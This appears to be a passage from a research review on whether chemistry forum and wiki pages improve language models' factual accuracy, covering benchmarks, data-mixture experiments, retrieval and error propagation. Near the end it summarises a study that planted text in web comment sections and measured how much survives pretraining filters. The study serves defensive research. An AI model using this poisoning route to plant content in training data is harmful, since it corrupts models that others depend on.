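Short-answer questions avoid the problem, and they show much larger gaps between some models. On ChemBench, GPT-4o scored 61% and the reasoning model o1 scored 64%. On ChemIQ, which has no answer options, the reasoning models beat the others by more than 40 points. ChemIQ also differs in subject, focusing on the structure of molecules, so the format isn't the only reason for the larger gap.

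### Fluent answers with wrong numbers

Written answers are harder to mark. Many older tests scored a model's answer by counting the words and phrases it shared with a reference answer, and *ChemLLM* points out that this can reward an answer for similar style even if its facts are wrong. For example, if the reference is "Vanillin melts at 81 °C", the wrong answer "Vanillin melts at 91 °C" shares four of its five words with the reference, while the correct answer "Its melting point is 81 °C" shares only two of its six.

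Scoring the number itself solves this, but the developer has to decide how much error to accept. ChemPro has two scores for numerical questions, one for exact matches and one that accepts an error of up to 10% of the average of the two numbers. If the right answer is 81 °C, the looser rule accepts anything from about 73 to 89 °C. If the question asks for the same melting point in kelvin, the rule accepts the equivalent of about 47 to 118 °C, because the same temperature is a larger number in kelvin. The wrong answer of 91 °C would then pass. This tolerance is reasonable for a long calculation, where small rounding errors add up, but much too loose for a fact that a model should know.

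The answer key may also be wrong. One ChemPro question asks how many moles of electrons there are in 2 moles of fluoride ions, and the key gives 2. A fluoride ion has ten electrons, so the answer is 20, unless the question was only about the extra electron that gives each ion its charge. On another question, about which element has the lowest specific heat capacity, the model chose osmium, but the key gives lead. Baranwal and Vyas explain that web pages often list 0.13 J/g·K for both elements, while the more precise figure for lead is 0.128. Training on more pages with the rounded number would not have helped.

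A strict answer key can mark correct answers wrong. A molecule may have several valid systematic names, but earlier tests usually accepted only the one in PubChem. ChemIQ accepts any name that naming software converts back to the correct structure.

### Scores of the newest models

The most recent scores are for harder tasks than those in ChemBench or MMLU. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems based on 117 papers and patents. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%. With only 99 problems, the margin of error could be as large as 7 points, so the scores don't show which of the first two models is better. GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecules, but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting numerical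 properties. Predicting the result of an experiment is harder than recalling a melting point, so the low score there is weak evidence about how well the model recalls facts. OpenAI notes that the published sources may have been in the models' training data.

Anthropic uses a test called Organic Chemistry v2. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 69% on it, up from the previous best of 66% for a Claude model, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the release.

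Chemistry tests quickly become less useful as models improve. ChemIQ came out in May 2025, when the best models scored 57%. Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence* reports that GPT-5 scored 70.2% a few months later and was almost perfect on four of the eight types of question. It solved only 3 of 50 questions that required working out a molecule's structure from two-dimensional NMR data. Research tasks have stayed difficult for longer than exam questions. In *FrontierScience* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad problems in science and 25% on research problems. The errors included faulty reasoning, miscalculations and wrong facts.

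Safety filters make recent models' scores harder to interpret. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) asked models to calculate properties such as molecular weight, and Claude Fable 5 refused a noticeable share of the questions. When a filter blocks a question, evaluators can count it as wrong or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 68 of the other 80 right. Its score is 68% if refusals count as errors and 85% if the evaluator leaves them out. If the older model answers 15 of the 20 correctly, the combined score is 83%. For research on training text, the 85% score is the closest measure of the model's own accuracy, but it may be too high if the blocked questions were the hardest.

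### Testing knowledge without asking questions

Bran and colleagues also measured knowledge by checking which statements a model assigns a higher probability to, without asking it questions. They took factual descriptions of molecules and crystals and made a false version of each by replacing one sentence with a sentence from another description. For example, a description of vanillin might say in one sentence that it has a benzene ring and in the next that it is the main flavour in vanilla extract. The false version might replace the second sentence with one about a metal.

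For each version, the model's average log-probability per token shows how likely it finds the text. The chemical-competence score is the gap between the averages for true and altered descriptions, divided by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary within each group:

score = (average for true text − average for altered text) / pooled standard deviation

Suppose the average is −2.0 for the true descriptions and −2.2 for the altered ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is then 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, the model would rate a random true description as more likely than a random altered one about 61% of the time. A model that couldn't distinguish them would score 0, which corresponds to 50%. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.35 before any extra chemistry training.

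This method works on a model that has never learned to answer questions, so a developer can use it straight after pretraining. Refusals, answer formats and absurd answer options don't affect the results. But a model that knows no chemistry could still notice that a sentence from another description doesn't fit the text around it. The replacement sentence may also be true of the original compound, since many compounds are white solids. Changing only one fact would better test whether a model knows it, for example by comparing "Vanillin melts at 81 °C" with "Vanillin melts at 91 °C".

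## What adding chemistry text does to accuracy

Adding chemistry pages to a model's training data usually raises its chemistry scores by a few points. The gain depends on how much of the same material the data already contained. Web corpora contain plenty of encyclopedia and forum text, so adding more mostly repeats facts already in the data.

No one seems to have published a direct comparison of two models that differ only in whether their training data included chemistry forum threads or wiki pages. The available evidence comes from trivia questions, models trained on mixtures of chemistry text, and tests in which a model is given pages while it answers.

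### Counting the pages that state a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many documents in a training corpus could have taught a model the answer to a trivia question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", their software looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 such documents existed, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The counts are rough, because when the team read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of those documents contained enough to answer the question.

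The team checked how people did, in case questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the background text scored highest on the questions with the fewest matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

To test cause and effect, the team then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. They picked 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every matching document (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had once had many matching documents, and about as badly on questions that had few. It also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse in general.

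If BLOOM's accuracy rose evenly between those two points, each tenfold increase in documents added about 10 percentage points, and going from 10 documents to 11 would add less than half a point. A forum thread about a famous acid therefore changes almost nothing, because thousands of pages already cover it. If a thread about an obscure solvent is only the second page to state a fact, the model will probably still get that fact wrong. To change the model's answers, a developer needs many more pages on rarely covered facts, and few such pages exist.

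Collecting text from more sources may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each of a set of quiz questions in four mixed corpora and Wikipedia. The rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the questions fell in the same order. A fact that is rare in one corpus is therefore usually rare in the others. Chemistry sources may overlap less than these did, because databases and patents hold millions of chemical facts that prose seldom states.

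Later work found a less simple link between frequency and accuracy. In *LMEnt* (2025), researchers tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps on questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Between tests, the model forgot roughly 5% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned roughly 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. It learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, which is one reason to add specialised text late.

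The name that a page uses also matters. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often a subject, and each of its names, appeared in the training text of Pythia-12B, an open model. Accuracy rose with both counts, but the subject's total predicted it better. So a model partly combines what it reads under different names. Saadi and Wang's drug questions showed that this has limits in chemistry.

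Rare facts cause errors even when every training page is correct. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a model's error rate on arbitrary facts after pretraining should be at least the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, at least 20% of the birthdays the model gives should be wrong. Melting points are less arbitrary than birthdays because similar molecules often have similar ones, so the rule probably overstates the problem for chemistry. The rule still gives a modest reason to include a wiki that only repeats facts found elsewhere, because the repetition leaves fewer facts that appear only once.

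An average score can hide changes in accuracy on rare knowledge. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common evaluation practices obscure how models behave on such knowledge. Adding a batch of pages could improve a model's answers about uncommon compounds without raising its score on a chemistry test full of textbook questions.

### Storage and useless text

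The model's capacity to store facts could also be a limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training a model on biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because they drew the facts at random, they could calculate the minimum number of bits needed to record them and compare it with the number of parameters in the model.

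The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in the training text, in varied wording. When each fact appeared 100 times, a GPT-2 model stored about 1 bit per parameter. The researchers estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

A rough calculation suggests that the amount of training text limits how many chemical facts a model can learn more than the model's size does. If each of PubChem's 119 million compounds had one melting point between 0 and 300 °C, recorded to the nearest degree, each value would take log₂(300), or about 8 bits. The whole set would need about a billion bits, which would fill some 500 million parameters, a small part of a 7-billion-parameter model. But a sentence stating a melting point takes about ten tokens, so 1,000 sentences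 for each compound would come to 1.2 trillion tokens. That is a fifth of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B, for a single property.

This helps reconcile the 2-bit result with a more pessimistic projection by Kandpal and colleagues, who estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. They extended a trend in which the model grew while each fact stayed rare, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li repeated each fact and kept the model small.

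When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on seven tokens of junk for every token of useful text, and presented each useful fact 100 times, the model's capacity for those facts fell 20-fold. Raising the number of presentations to 300 let the model store a third as much as a junk-free model stored after 100, and raising it to 1,000 let it store about three-quarters as much.

An easier remedy was to put a special token at the start of every useful passage, which cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. The model wasn't told what the token meant, but during training it learned to store more from the passages that carried it. A developer could get a similar effect by leaving the site's address at the top of each page, so the model could tell a chemistry wiki from a spam site at the first token. Ordinary text extraction drops this address.

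The experiment is a limited guide to forum text. Its invented biographies were uniform and always true, and its junk text had no value. In a general corpus, chemistry threads sit among novels, news and computer code, which teach the model other things it needs. The result shows that other training text can interfere with learning a fact, but the 20-fold figure is specific to the experiment's mixture.

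### Removing or reweighting whole kinds of page

Researchers can also remove a whole kind of source from the training data and see which answers get worse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports this experiment on the Pile, a public corpus of 22 mostly English sources. The researchers removed each domain in turn, trained a model on the remaining text, and tested it on question sets in five groups, based on the kind of source the questions came from.

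The design isolates Wikipedia, but it cannot show what Wikipedia contributes to accuracy on chemistry questions, because none of the question sets in the academic group is about chemistry. The group includes elementary-school science and several reading tests. The researchers also note that Wikipedia, books and web crawls all contain some academic information, so a model trained without the academic domain could still have learned many of the same facts from the others.

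Further training on Wikipedia can do surprisingly little for a model already trained on web text. T5, a 2019 model, was trained mainly on C4, a collection of web text. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), researchers trained it further on English Wikipedia, using the same task of filling in randomly hidden stretches of text. This had "virtually no effect" on its accuracy on two sets of questions whose answers come from Wikipedia articles. A model trained from scratch on Wikipedia alone did much worse however long it trained, probably because Wikipedia is too small and the model overfitted, memorising the text without learning to generalise from it.

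A different exercise on Wikipedia text did improve the model's answers significantly. The researchers hid only the informative parts of a sentence, such as names and dates. In "Vanillin melts at 81 °C", this would mean hiding the number more often than the words "melts at". Modern language models predict every token, so developers cannot copy the method exactly, but rewriting pages as questions and answers is a close substitute. Mirza and colleagues did this for the chemistry conversations in the later version of ChemPile.

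*Organize the Web* (2025) describes *WebOrganizer*, a more recent tool that sorts web pages by topic and format, so that a developer can change the share of science pages or question-and-answer forums without changing the rest. Training one-billion-parameter models on a general web corpus with new proportions raised the score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, from 30.3% to 32.7%. This increased the part of the score above chance by almost half.

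The same reweighting did not help with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that its makers had already filtered for educational value, where the score went from 34.3% to 34.2%. Quality filters and topic weights seem to have overlapping effects, so a developer who has applied one may gain little from the other. Few of MMLU's questions are about chemistry, so a mixture tuned to raise the overall score could do so with less chemistry text. Because the reweighting changed the whole mixture, the results also don't show what forum pages contributed on their own.

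### Chemistry pages added to a finished model

*MiST* comes closer to the question, because Bran and colleagues added chemistry text to a general model and tested the result on ChemBench. They compared the standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with two other versions. One was also fine-tuned on chemistry exercises, and the other was first trained on 2.9 billion tokens of mostly chemistry text and then given the same kind of fine-tuning.

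| ChemBench topic | Points added by the chemistry text | Original model | Fine-tuning only | Chemistry text, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic | +6.52 | 46.70% | 51.08% | 57.60% |
| Analytical | +6.50 | 25.00% | 34.20% | 40.70% |
| Materials science | +6.25 | 35.84% | 42.50% | 48.75% |
| General | +6.05 | 33.56% | 38.25% | 44.30% |
| Technical | +5.26 | 42.11% | 44.74% | 50.00% |
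| Organic | +3.97 | 44.99% | 46.15% | 50.12% |
| Physical | +3.68 | 20.60% | 35.10% | 38.78% |
| Medicinal chemistry preference | +2.10 | 45.40% | 50.00% | 52.10% |
| Toxicity and safety | −0.15 | 21.33% | 26.52% | 26.37% |
| Total | +4.46 | 35.06% | 40.95% | 45.41% |

Fine-tuning alone added 5.9 points to the total and the chemistry text another 4.5. The total is the plain average of the nine topic scores, so a topic with a few dozen questions counts as much as one with a thousand. Five of the topics (organic, physical, general, preference, and toxicity and safety) have 2,418 questions between them in the version of ChemBench described earlier. If each of those questions counts equally, the chemistry text raised the score from 41.0% to 43.2%. That gain of 2.2 points is about half the reported 4.5, and the margin of error on each score is about 2 points.

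Accuracy on toxicity and safety questions did not improve. The scores of 26.52% and 26.37% on 675 questions differ by one answer. This is the most disappointing result in the table because wrong answers on this topic are the most likely to hurt somebody. The answers may be in hazard databases, as Mirza and colleagues suspected. The sample of 2.9 billion tokens may also have mentioned most of the substances only once or twice. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

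The chemical-competence score, which measures how much more probability a model assigns to true descriptions than to altered ones, also rose after training on the chemistry text. It went from 0.352 to 0.404 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.406 to 0.445 for the 7-billion-parameter version. In the bell-curve picture, the smaller model would assign the true description a higher probability about 61% of the time instead of 60%.

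Fine-tuning then took the smaller model to 0.707, or about 69%. The test favours fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that it teaches more chemistry than reading does. The fine-tuning data and the test both used molecule descriptions from SMolInstruct, a collection of chemistry exercises. A model trained to write such descriptions will assign a higher probability to their usual wording, whether or not it has learned more chemistry. The score therefore partly reflects a familiar style, even if no test item appeared in training.

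The chemistry text had a much clearer effect on notation. Bran and colleagues measured how well a model separates correct SMILES strings from copies with characters missing. On the scale used for the competence score, the smaller model rose from 0.955 to 1.561 after training on the chemistry text, and then only to 1.650 after fine-tuning. This fits the corpus, which had SMILES strings inserted into it. The notation appeared hundreds of thousands of times in training, far more often than any one fact about a given molecule.

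Adding text can also damage what a model knew before. In a separate experiment, where the added chemistry text included little about materials, Bran and colleagues asked models to propose a crystalline material made from given elements. The original model gave a valid answer 58.6% of the time. Training on the chemistry text cut this to 1.2%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 34.8%. A model that had only the fine-tuning reached 87.4%. They think the new text replaced some of the model's earlier knowledge and weakened its ability to follow instructions, so part of the drop may be due to the format of the answers.

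Forum and wiki pages could have entered *MiST* only through the 1.4 billion tokens of web text, and the way the team chose that text made it hard for forum pages to get in. They started from FineWeb-Edu, not the full web crawl. They took the sites that appear most often and labelled a site "chemistry" only if nearly all its pages were about chemistry. Mixed sites, such as a school's website, went unused. This gave about 10,000 chemistry texts and 50,000 others as examples. From these the team calculated how much more common each word is in chemistry texts, and scored every page in the corpus:

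score = (1 / N) × Σ w, where w = (frequency in chemistry texts) / (frequency in other texts)

N is the number of words on the page, and w counts as 0 for any word that is no more common in chemistry texts than elsewhere. The team kept pages that scored above 4, which made up about one token in every thousand. If a 20-word forum reply has a single specialist term that is 100 times as common in chemistry texts, that term alone contributes 100 / 20 = 5, so the reply passes. With another 20 words of friendly explanation, the contribution drops to 2.5 and the reply probably fails. Pages dense with technical terms therefore score well, while the thread about greasy homemade soap would almost certainly score too low.

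The team did not report how many forum or encyclopedia pages remained, and they did not train a version without those pages. The 4.5-point gain can therefore only be attributed to the whole mixture of web pages, papers, generated sentences about compounds and inserted SMILES strings.

### Chemistry text from the start of pretraining

A developer who can afford to pretrain a model can also mix in the chemistry text from the beginning. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), at the training-data company DatologyAI, tried this in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of Dolma, an open general corpus. In some runs, between 0.1% and 5% of the tokens came from one of three specialised collections of about 300 million tokens each: ChemPile, music written in text notation, and mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned every model on the same specialised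 collection and stopped as soon as its predictions on held-out text got worse.

Such a small collection has to repeat many times. If T is the number of pretraining tokens, δ the share of them that is specialised and D the number of tokens in the collection, the collection repeats Tδ / D times. When δ is 5%, that is 200 billion × 0.05 / 300 million, or about 33 times.

For ChemPile, the best mixture gave a loss only 0.8% lower on held-out chemistry text than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. If the ordinary model had a loss of 1.5 per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the correct tokens would be about 22.3%, compared with about 22.6% for the model trained on the best mixture.

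The reduction in computation looks larger. A model with chemistry mixed in matched the best ordinary model with 1.40 times fewer pretraining tokens, about 143 billion instead of 200 billion. The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly late in training, so a tiny improvement takes many tokens. In a third comparison, mixing in ChemPile closed 23% of the gap between a one-billion-parameter model and an ordinary model three times as large.

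Baek and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to reduced overfitting. In fine-tuning, the model trains only on the specialised collection, and after about five passes it starts to memorise the text and perform worse on new material. In pretraining, the chemistry is mixed with general text, and the collection can be repeated dozens of times without this problem. A model that has already learned some of the collection also needs less fine-tuning, and so loses less general knowledge.

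Chemistry improved the least of the three subjects. Loss was 2.0% lower with the music collection and 1.5% lower with the proofs. The team attributes the difference to Dolma already containing a good deal of chemistry, which left the ordinary model less to learn. A web crawl includes many pages that explain what an acid is, but few melodies written in letters and numbers.

Specialised text adds more when the general corpus contains less of the subject. Researchers tested this with translation from English to Japanese, where they could control the overlap between the two. They pretrained small models on mixtures with different amounts of ordinary Japanese text and measured how much it helped to add translated sentence pairs early. The early pairs lowered the loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the mixture, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%.

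How well the general corpus covers a field is harder to predict. The team tried five measures of similarity between Dolma and the three collections, and the measures disagreed about which collection was closest. Only the loss of the ordinary model after fine-tuning put all three in the right order. A developer would have to fine-tune a model to get that figure, and doing so would already answer most of the question.

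The ChemPile sample came from the parts with textbooks, worked problems, Stack Exchange threads and generated conversations. It left out the tables of chemical data, which least resemble ordinary web pages. If the team drew from those parts in proportion to their size, raw Stack Exchange threads made up about 4% of the sample, and most of those were about physics. The experiment did not test forum text separately. If the team's explanation is right, forum and encyclopedia text would help even less than the 0.8% for the mixture, because general corpora already contain that kind of chemistry.

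Lower loss did lead to somewhat better answers. On ChemBench's general chemistry questions, models with chemistry text mixed in at 2% beat the ordinary models by several points at most of the pretraining run sizes tested. This section has only 149 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the pattern across several runs is more convincing than any one difference.

The team's results for smaller collections matter for anyone who wants to add one forum. They cut the music collection to 30 million and then 3 million tokens. In long pretraining runs, mixing in these smaller sets from the start stopped helping and sometimes did harm, because even a 0.1% share repeated the text too often. Adding the text only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better for the 30-million-token set, but the model still overfitted the 3-million-token set.

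Chemistry Stack Exchange, at 7 million tokens, falls between the two. At a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token run, the model would read every thread about 29 times. A developer would do better to add the threads late and in small amounts, or to combine them with other chemistry text until the collection is large enough to repeat without harm.

### Textbooks with forum threads

ARCHE-Chem is one of the few chemistry models whose developers say how much forum text they used. *Autonomous Chemical Mechanistic Discovery through Agentic Reasoning and Validation* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which was built to help run Gaussian, a program that calculates the energies and shapes of molecules. The developers continued pretraining Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on 105 textbooks and manuals and 432 expert forum discussions. They also fine-tuned it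 on question-and-answer examples that they wrote from the same material and that experts checked by hand.

ARCHE-Chem was tested against 15 other models on four kinds of task. On basic concepts of computational chemistry and Gaussian, it scored 70.65%, while GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 82.71%. ARCHE-Chem came first on the three practical tasks. It scored 65.60% at writing the line of keywords that tells Gaussian which calculation to run, against 44.80% for the runner-up, OpenAI's o3-mini. It scored 80.30% at interpreting results and 87.60% at diagnosing failed calculations, leading the next-best models by only 1.3 and 3.9 points.

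A small model trained on the right documents can evidently beat much larger ones on narrow practical tasks, though the larger ones still have better general knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that the practical tasks closely match the training material. Forum discussions of Gaussian are mostly about which settings work together and why a calculation crashed, topics that textbooks tend to skip.

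Other parts of ARCHE-Chem could account for some of its lead. The system writes several answers to each question, and a second model, trained to spot invalid settings, picks the best one. This selection step can raise the score without any new knowledge. The main article compares complete systems and does not separate the effect of the threads from the effects of the books or the selection step.

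The biggest lead was in writing keywords, which the manuals document in full. This is evidence against the forum threads accounting for most of the gain, because they specialize in troubleshooting and should have helped most with diagnosing failed calculations. However, large general models may have read the same public threads during pretraining, which could also explain the smaller lead in troubleshooting.

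All four tasks also concern software. A wrong keyword produces an error message that one user can post and another can explain, so software threads often end with a fix that was shown to work. Threads about laboratory chemistry have no such automatic check, and a model trained on them might gain less.

### Giving the model the pages when it answers

A developer can also leave the pages out of training and use retrieval instead, in which a search program finds the passages that best match a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy on trivia questions depend less on how often a fact had appeared in training, but did not eliminate the dependence.

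*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared six sources in this way. Its 1,932 questions come from four tests, which cover MMLU's chemistry questions, college-level calculations, a multiple-choice set on molecules and reactions, and open-ended tasks such as predicting a reaction's product. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, the five top-ranked passages for each question. The table shows the results from combining the rankings of four search methods.

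| Source of passages | Number of passages | MMLU chemistry | Average of the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.17% | 29.58% |
| Wikipedia | 29.9 million | 50.17% | 31.63% |
| OpenStax textbooks | 5,521 | 52.48% | 32.66% |
| PubChem | 14.6 million | 48.84% | 31.22% |
| PubMed abstracts | 23.9 million | 48.18% | 30.00% |
| Research papers | 32.7 million | 44.55% | 31.09% |
| US patents | 143,000 | 49.17% | 39.98% |
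| All six | 101 million | 52.81% | 37.99% |

This is the only chemistry experiment here that isolates wiki text. Wikipedia added only one percentage point on the MMLU chemistry questions, or three more correct answers out of 303. With other search methods the score ranged from 47.52% to 50.83%, so Wikipedia sometimes lowered the score. None of the six sources was a forum.

The textbooks did a little better with a tiny fraction of the passages. They added ten correct answers, though this gain is also within the margin of error. Textbook prose resembles the questions, so a search program finds the right passage more easily. Research papers lowered the MMLU score by almost five points. A paper often shares a question's vocabulary but has nothing to do with its answer, so the model has to ignore five irrelevant passages.

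The large gains came from patents, almost all on the open-ended tasks, where the score rose from 29.00% to 56.68%. Patents describe many reactions, and the tasks are about reactions. PubChem helped little on these tasks, even though it is the largest collection of compounds. The passages the team took from it contain names, formulas, molecular weights and SMILES strings, not reactions or hazards.

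Stronger models had less to gain from basic facts. With all six sources, o1 went from 85.81% to 85.48% on the MMLU chemistry questions and GPT-4o from 74.59% to 73.92%. Both improved on the other three tests, and o1's average rose from 49.95% to 58.13%. Zhong and colleagues think the larger models had already learned the material MMLU covers, and Baek and colleagues give the same reason for ChemPile's small effect. The models may also have seen the MMLU questions themselves, since the test has been public for years.

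Current frontier models are far stronger than any in this comparison, so an encyclopedia article probably improves their answers on common chemistry even less. Retrieval should still help with facts that appear on very few pages, because a model given the right page doesn't need the fact to have appeared many times in its training data.

The difficulty is then finding the right page. On the open-ended tasks, retrieving from patents alone scored 56.68%, while retrieving from all six sources scored 45.83%, because less useful passages pushed the patents out of the top five. Retrieving more passages did not reliably fix this. On the MMLU chemistry questions, the score rose and then fell as the number of passages increased from one to fifteen.

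Searches can also fail when a question and an article name the same compound differently. A question may contain the SMILES string of vanillin while the relevant article uses only the word "vanillin", and a search program that compares wording can miss the article. Zhong and colleagues report that the search methods they tested cannot solve this problem. Software that converts the string to a common name before searching would help, as long as the compound has one.

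## How errors in forums and wikis reach the model's answers

Adding chemistry pages to the training data or the prompt helps only if the pages are correct. Wikipedia's drug pages are mostly correct on the points that researchers have checked. Forum posts probably vary more in accuracy, and the votes and replies that help a reader judge them are often missing from the training data.

### How accurate the pages are

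*Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring, Monzon Penza et al., 2014) compared the German Wikipedia's coverage of 100 randomly chosen drugs with the statements that two standard pharmacology textbooks had in common. Wikipedia contained 83.8% of these statements, and its accuracy was 99.7%. The English version, checked for 50 drugs, contained 93.1%, with similar accuracy. The paper defines accuracy as correct statements divided by all the textbook statements, but by that definition the German Wikipedia could not score above 83.8%, so the 99.7% must refer only to the statements it contained.

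The method favours well-known facts. The two German textbooks shared only about 55% of their content, and the study ignored the rest. It also didn't check claims that appear in Wikipedia but in neither book. A model has few other pages to learn such claims from, so errors in them would do the most damage.

Omissions were more common than errors. Coverage was worst for pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and gets rid of a drug), a category that included interactions with other drugs. The German Wikipedia had 68.0% of the statements in that category and 91.3% of those about what a drug is for. Kräenbring and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Wikipedia had answers to 40% of a set of drug questions and Medscape, a professional reference, had answers to 82.5%. Wikipedia's articles often lacked dosages, interactions and contraindications (conditions in which a patient should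 not take the drug). Wikipedia's style manual discourages detailed dosages. A model trained on these pages will learn a drug's uses more reliably than its dangers.

Errors in chemical structures may be harder to remove. In 2016, the *Journal of Chemical Education* published a letter by Michel Mandler called "Glaring Chemical Errors Persist for Years on Wikipedia". According to *Wikipedians not amused* (2017), a chemistry blog post, Wikipedia's editors replied that the examples were obscure and that fixing one often took hours. The post describes a 2015 project that turned about 15,200 Wikipedia structures into a searchable collection and found a manageable number of errors, but the post gives no error rate.

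Some errors spread from one source to the next. According to the Sceptical Chymist blog post *Structurally unsound*, Ian Fleming worked out the three-dimensional arrangement of chlorophyll in 1967 and reckons that about half of later drawings get it wrong, including one on a book cover. The blog's writer found the error on Wikipedia too. Text extraction would drop a wrong drawing, but Wikipedia's chemistry pages also give structures as SMILES strings, where the same mistake can be a single character, `@` instead of `@@`.

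A wiki page's accuracy also depends on the day it is crawled. Gene Likens, who co-discovered acid rain in North America, has monitored Wikipedia's article on it since 2003. The Cary Institute, which Likens used to lead, reports that people edit the article almost daily and sometimes introduce serious errors. If an article were wrong on 2% of days, about one crawl in 50 would copy a wrong version. That copy would stay wrong in the corpus even if an editor fixed the live page an hour later.

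None of these checks covers a forum. Anyone can replace wrong text in a wiki, but a wrong forum post usually stays up with the correction below it. The 99.7% figure for drug articles is therefore weak evidence about Chemistry Stack Exchange, and even weaker evidence about hobbyist boards, where a post may have had no qualified readers.

### What plain text leaves out

A reader of Chemistry Stack Exchange sees each answer's score, its date, the comments under it, and a tick if the person who asked has accepted it. These don't prove that an answer is correct, since voters may not be experts and the person who asked is often badly placed to judge the chemistry. But a score of −4 is a strong warning, and so is a comment that the method gave off fumes. On Wikipedia, a missing citation might be a warning. The drug articles in the German study had 14.6 references on average, so a paragraph without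 any stands out.

Suppose someone writes that vanillin melts at 91 °C, and a reply says "No, 81 °C, you misread the table." If the training data includes only the first post, the model trains on only the false number. If it includes both, the model trains on each number once, and the word "No" helps it predict which one later text will use. ChemPile's Stack Exchange records leave out comments, so they would lose the reply.

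Keeping the error and its correction together may even be useful. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes adding fact-checked false claims to the fine-tuning data, each labelled as false and paired with the truth, so that they make up 5% to 10% of the tokens. A forum thread with a good correction is roughly similar, although the error is labelled only by a phrase such as "that's wrong".

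On ordinary websites, the opposite problem arises. Readers' comments get into the corpus, and nothing marks them as comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with their own text, then ran the copies through the filters that produced Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality:

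0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

So about one crawled page in 750 would reach the corpus with the new comment. Real comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%. The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, including the many that the filters discard. If pages with comments pass the filters as often as other pages, about 2.4% of the pages left in the corpus contain comments. The filters score whole documents, so a wrong comment under a good article enters the corpus with it. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments before extracting the text, or filter them separately.

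Forum posters also hedge, with phrases such as "I think" or "if I remember rightly", and this can get a false claim past an automatic fact-checker. In *On Fact and Frequency* (2025), language models classified a set of statements. When the researchers rephrased the false ones to express uncertainty, the models stopped calling about 25% of them false. The study doesn't count this as a mistake, because a hedged sentence has no clear truth value. But a developer who used a language model to remove false chemistry would still leave some wrong answers in the training data.

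### How a model learns a false statement

Suppose seven pages in a corpus say that vanillin melts at 81 °C and three say 91 °C, and nothing else distinguishes them. If the model gives 81 a probability of p and 91 the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 0.7, so training pushes the model towards the proportions in the corpus. A model that always gives its most probable answer will then output 81 every time. One that picks answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, will output 91 about 30% of the time.

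Models may do better than this if they can work out which answer is right. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test was the share of probability that a model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have written:

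share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong solution))

A model that only reproduced the proportions in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, and the three smaller ones scored below 50%. When every error followed the same false rule, none of the four preferred the correct solution, partly because the false solutions were slightly shorter and therefore more probable. Their scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. With a different false rule, the 86-million-parameter model did prefer the correct solution, scoring 55.6%, and Krestnikov cannot explain why.

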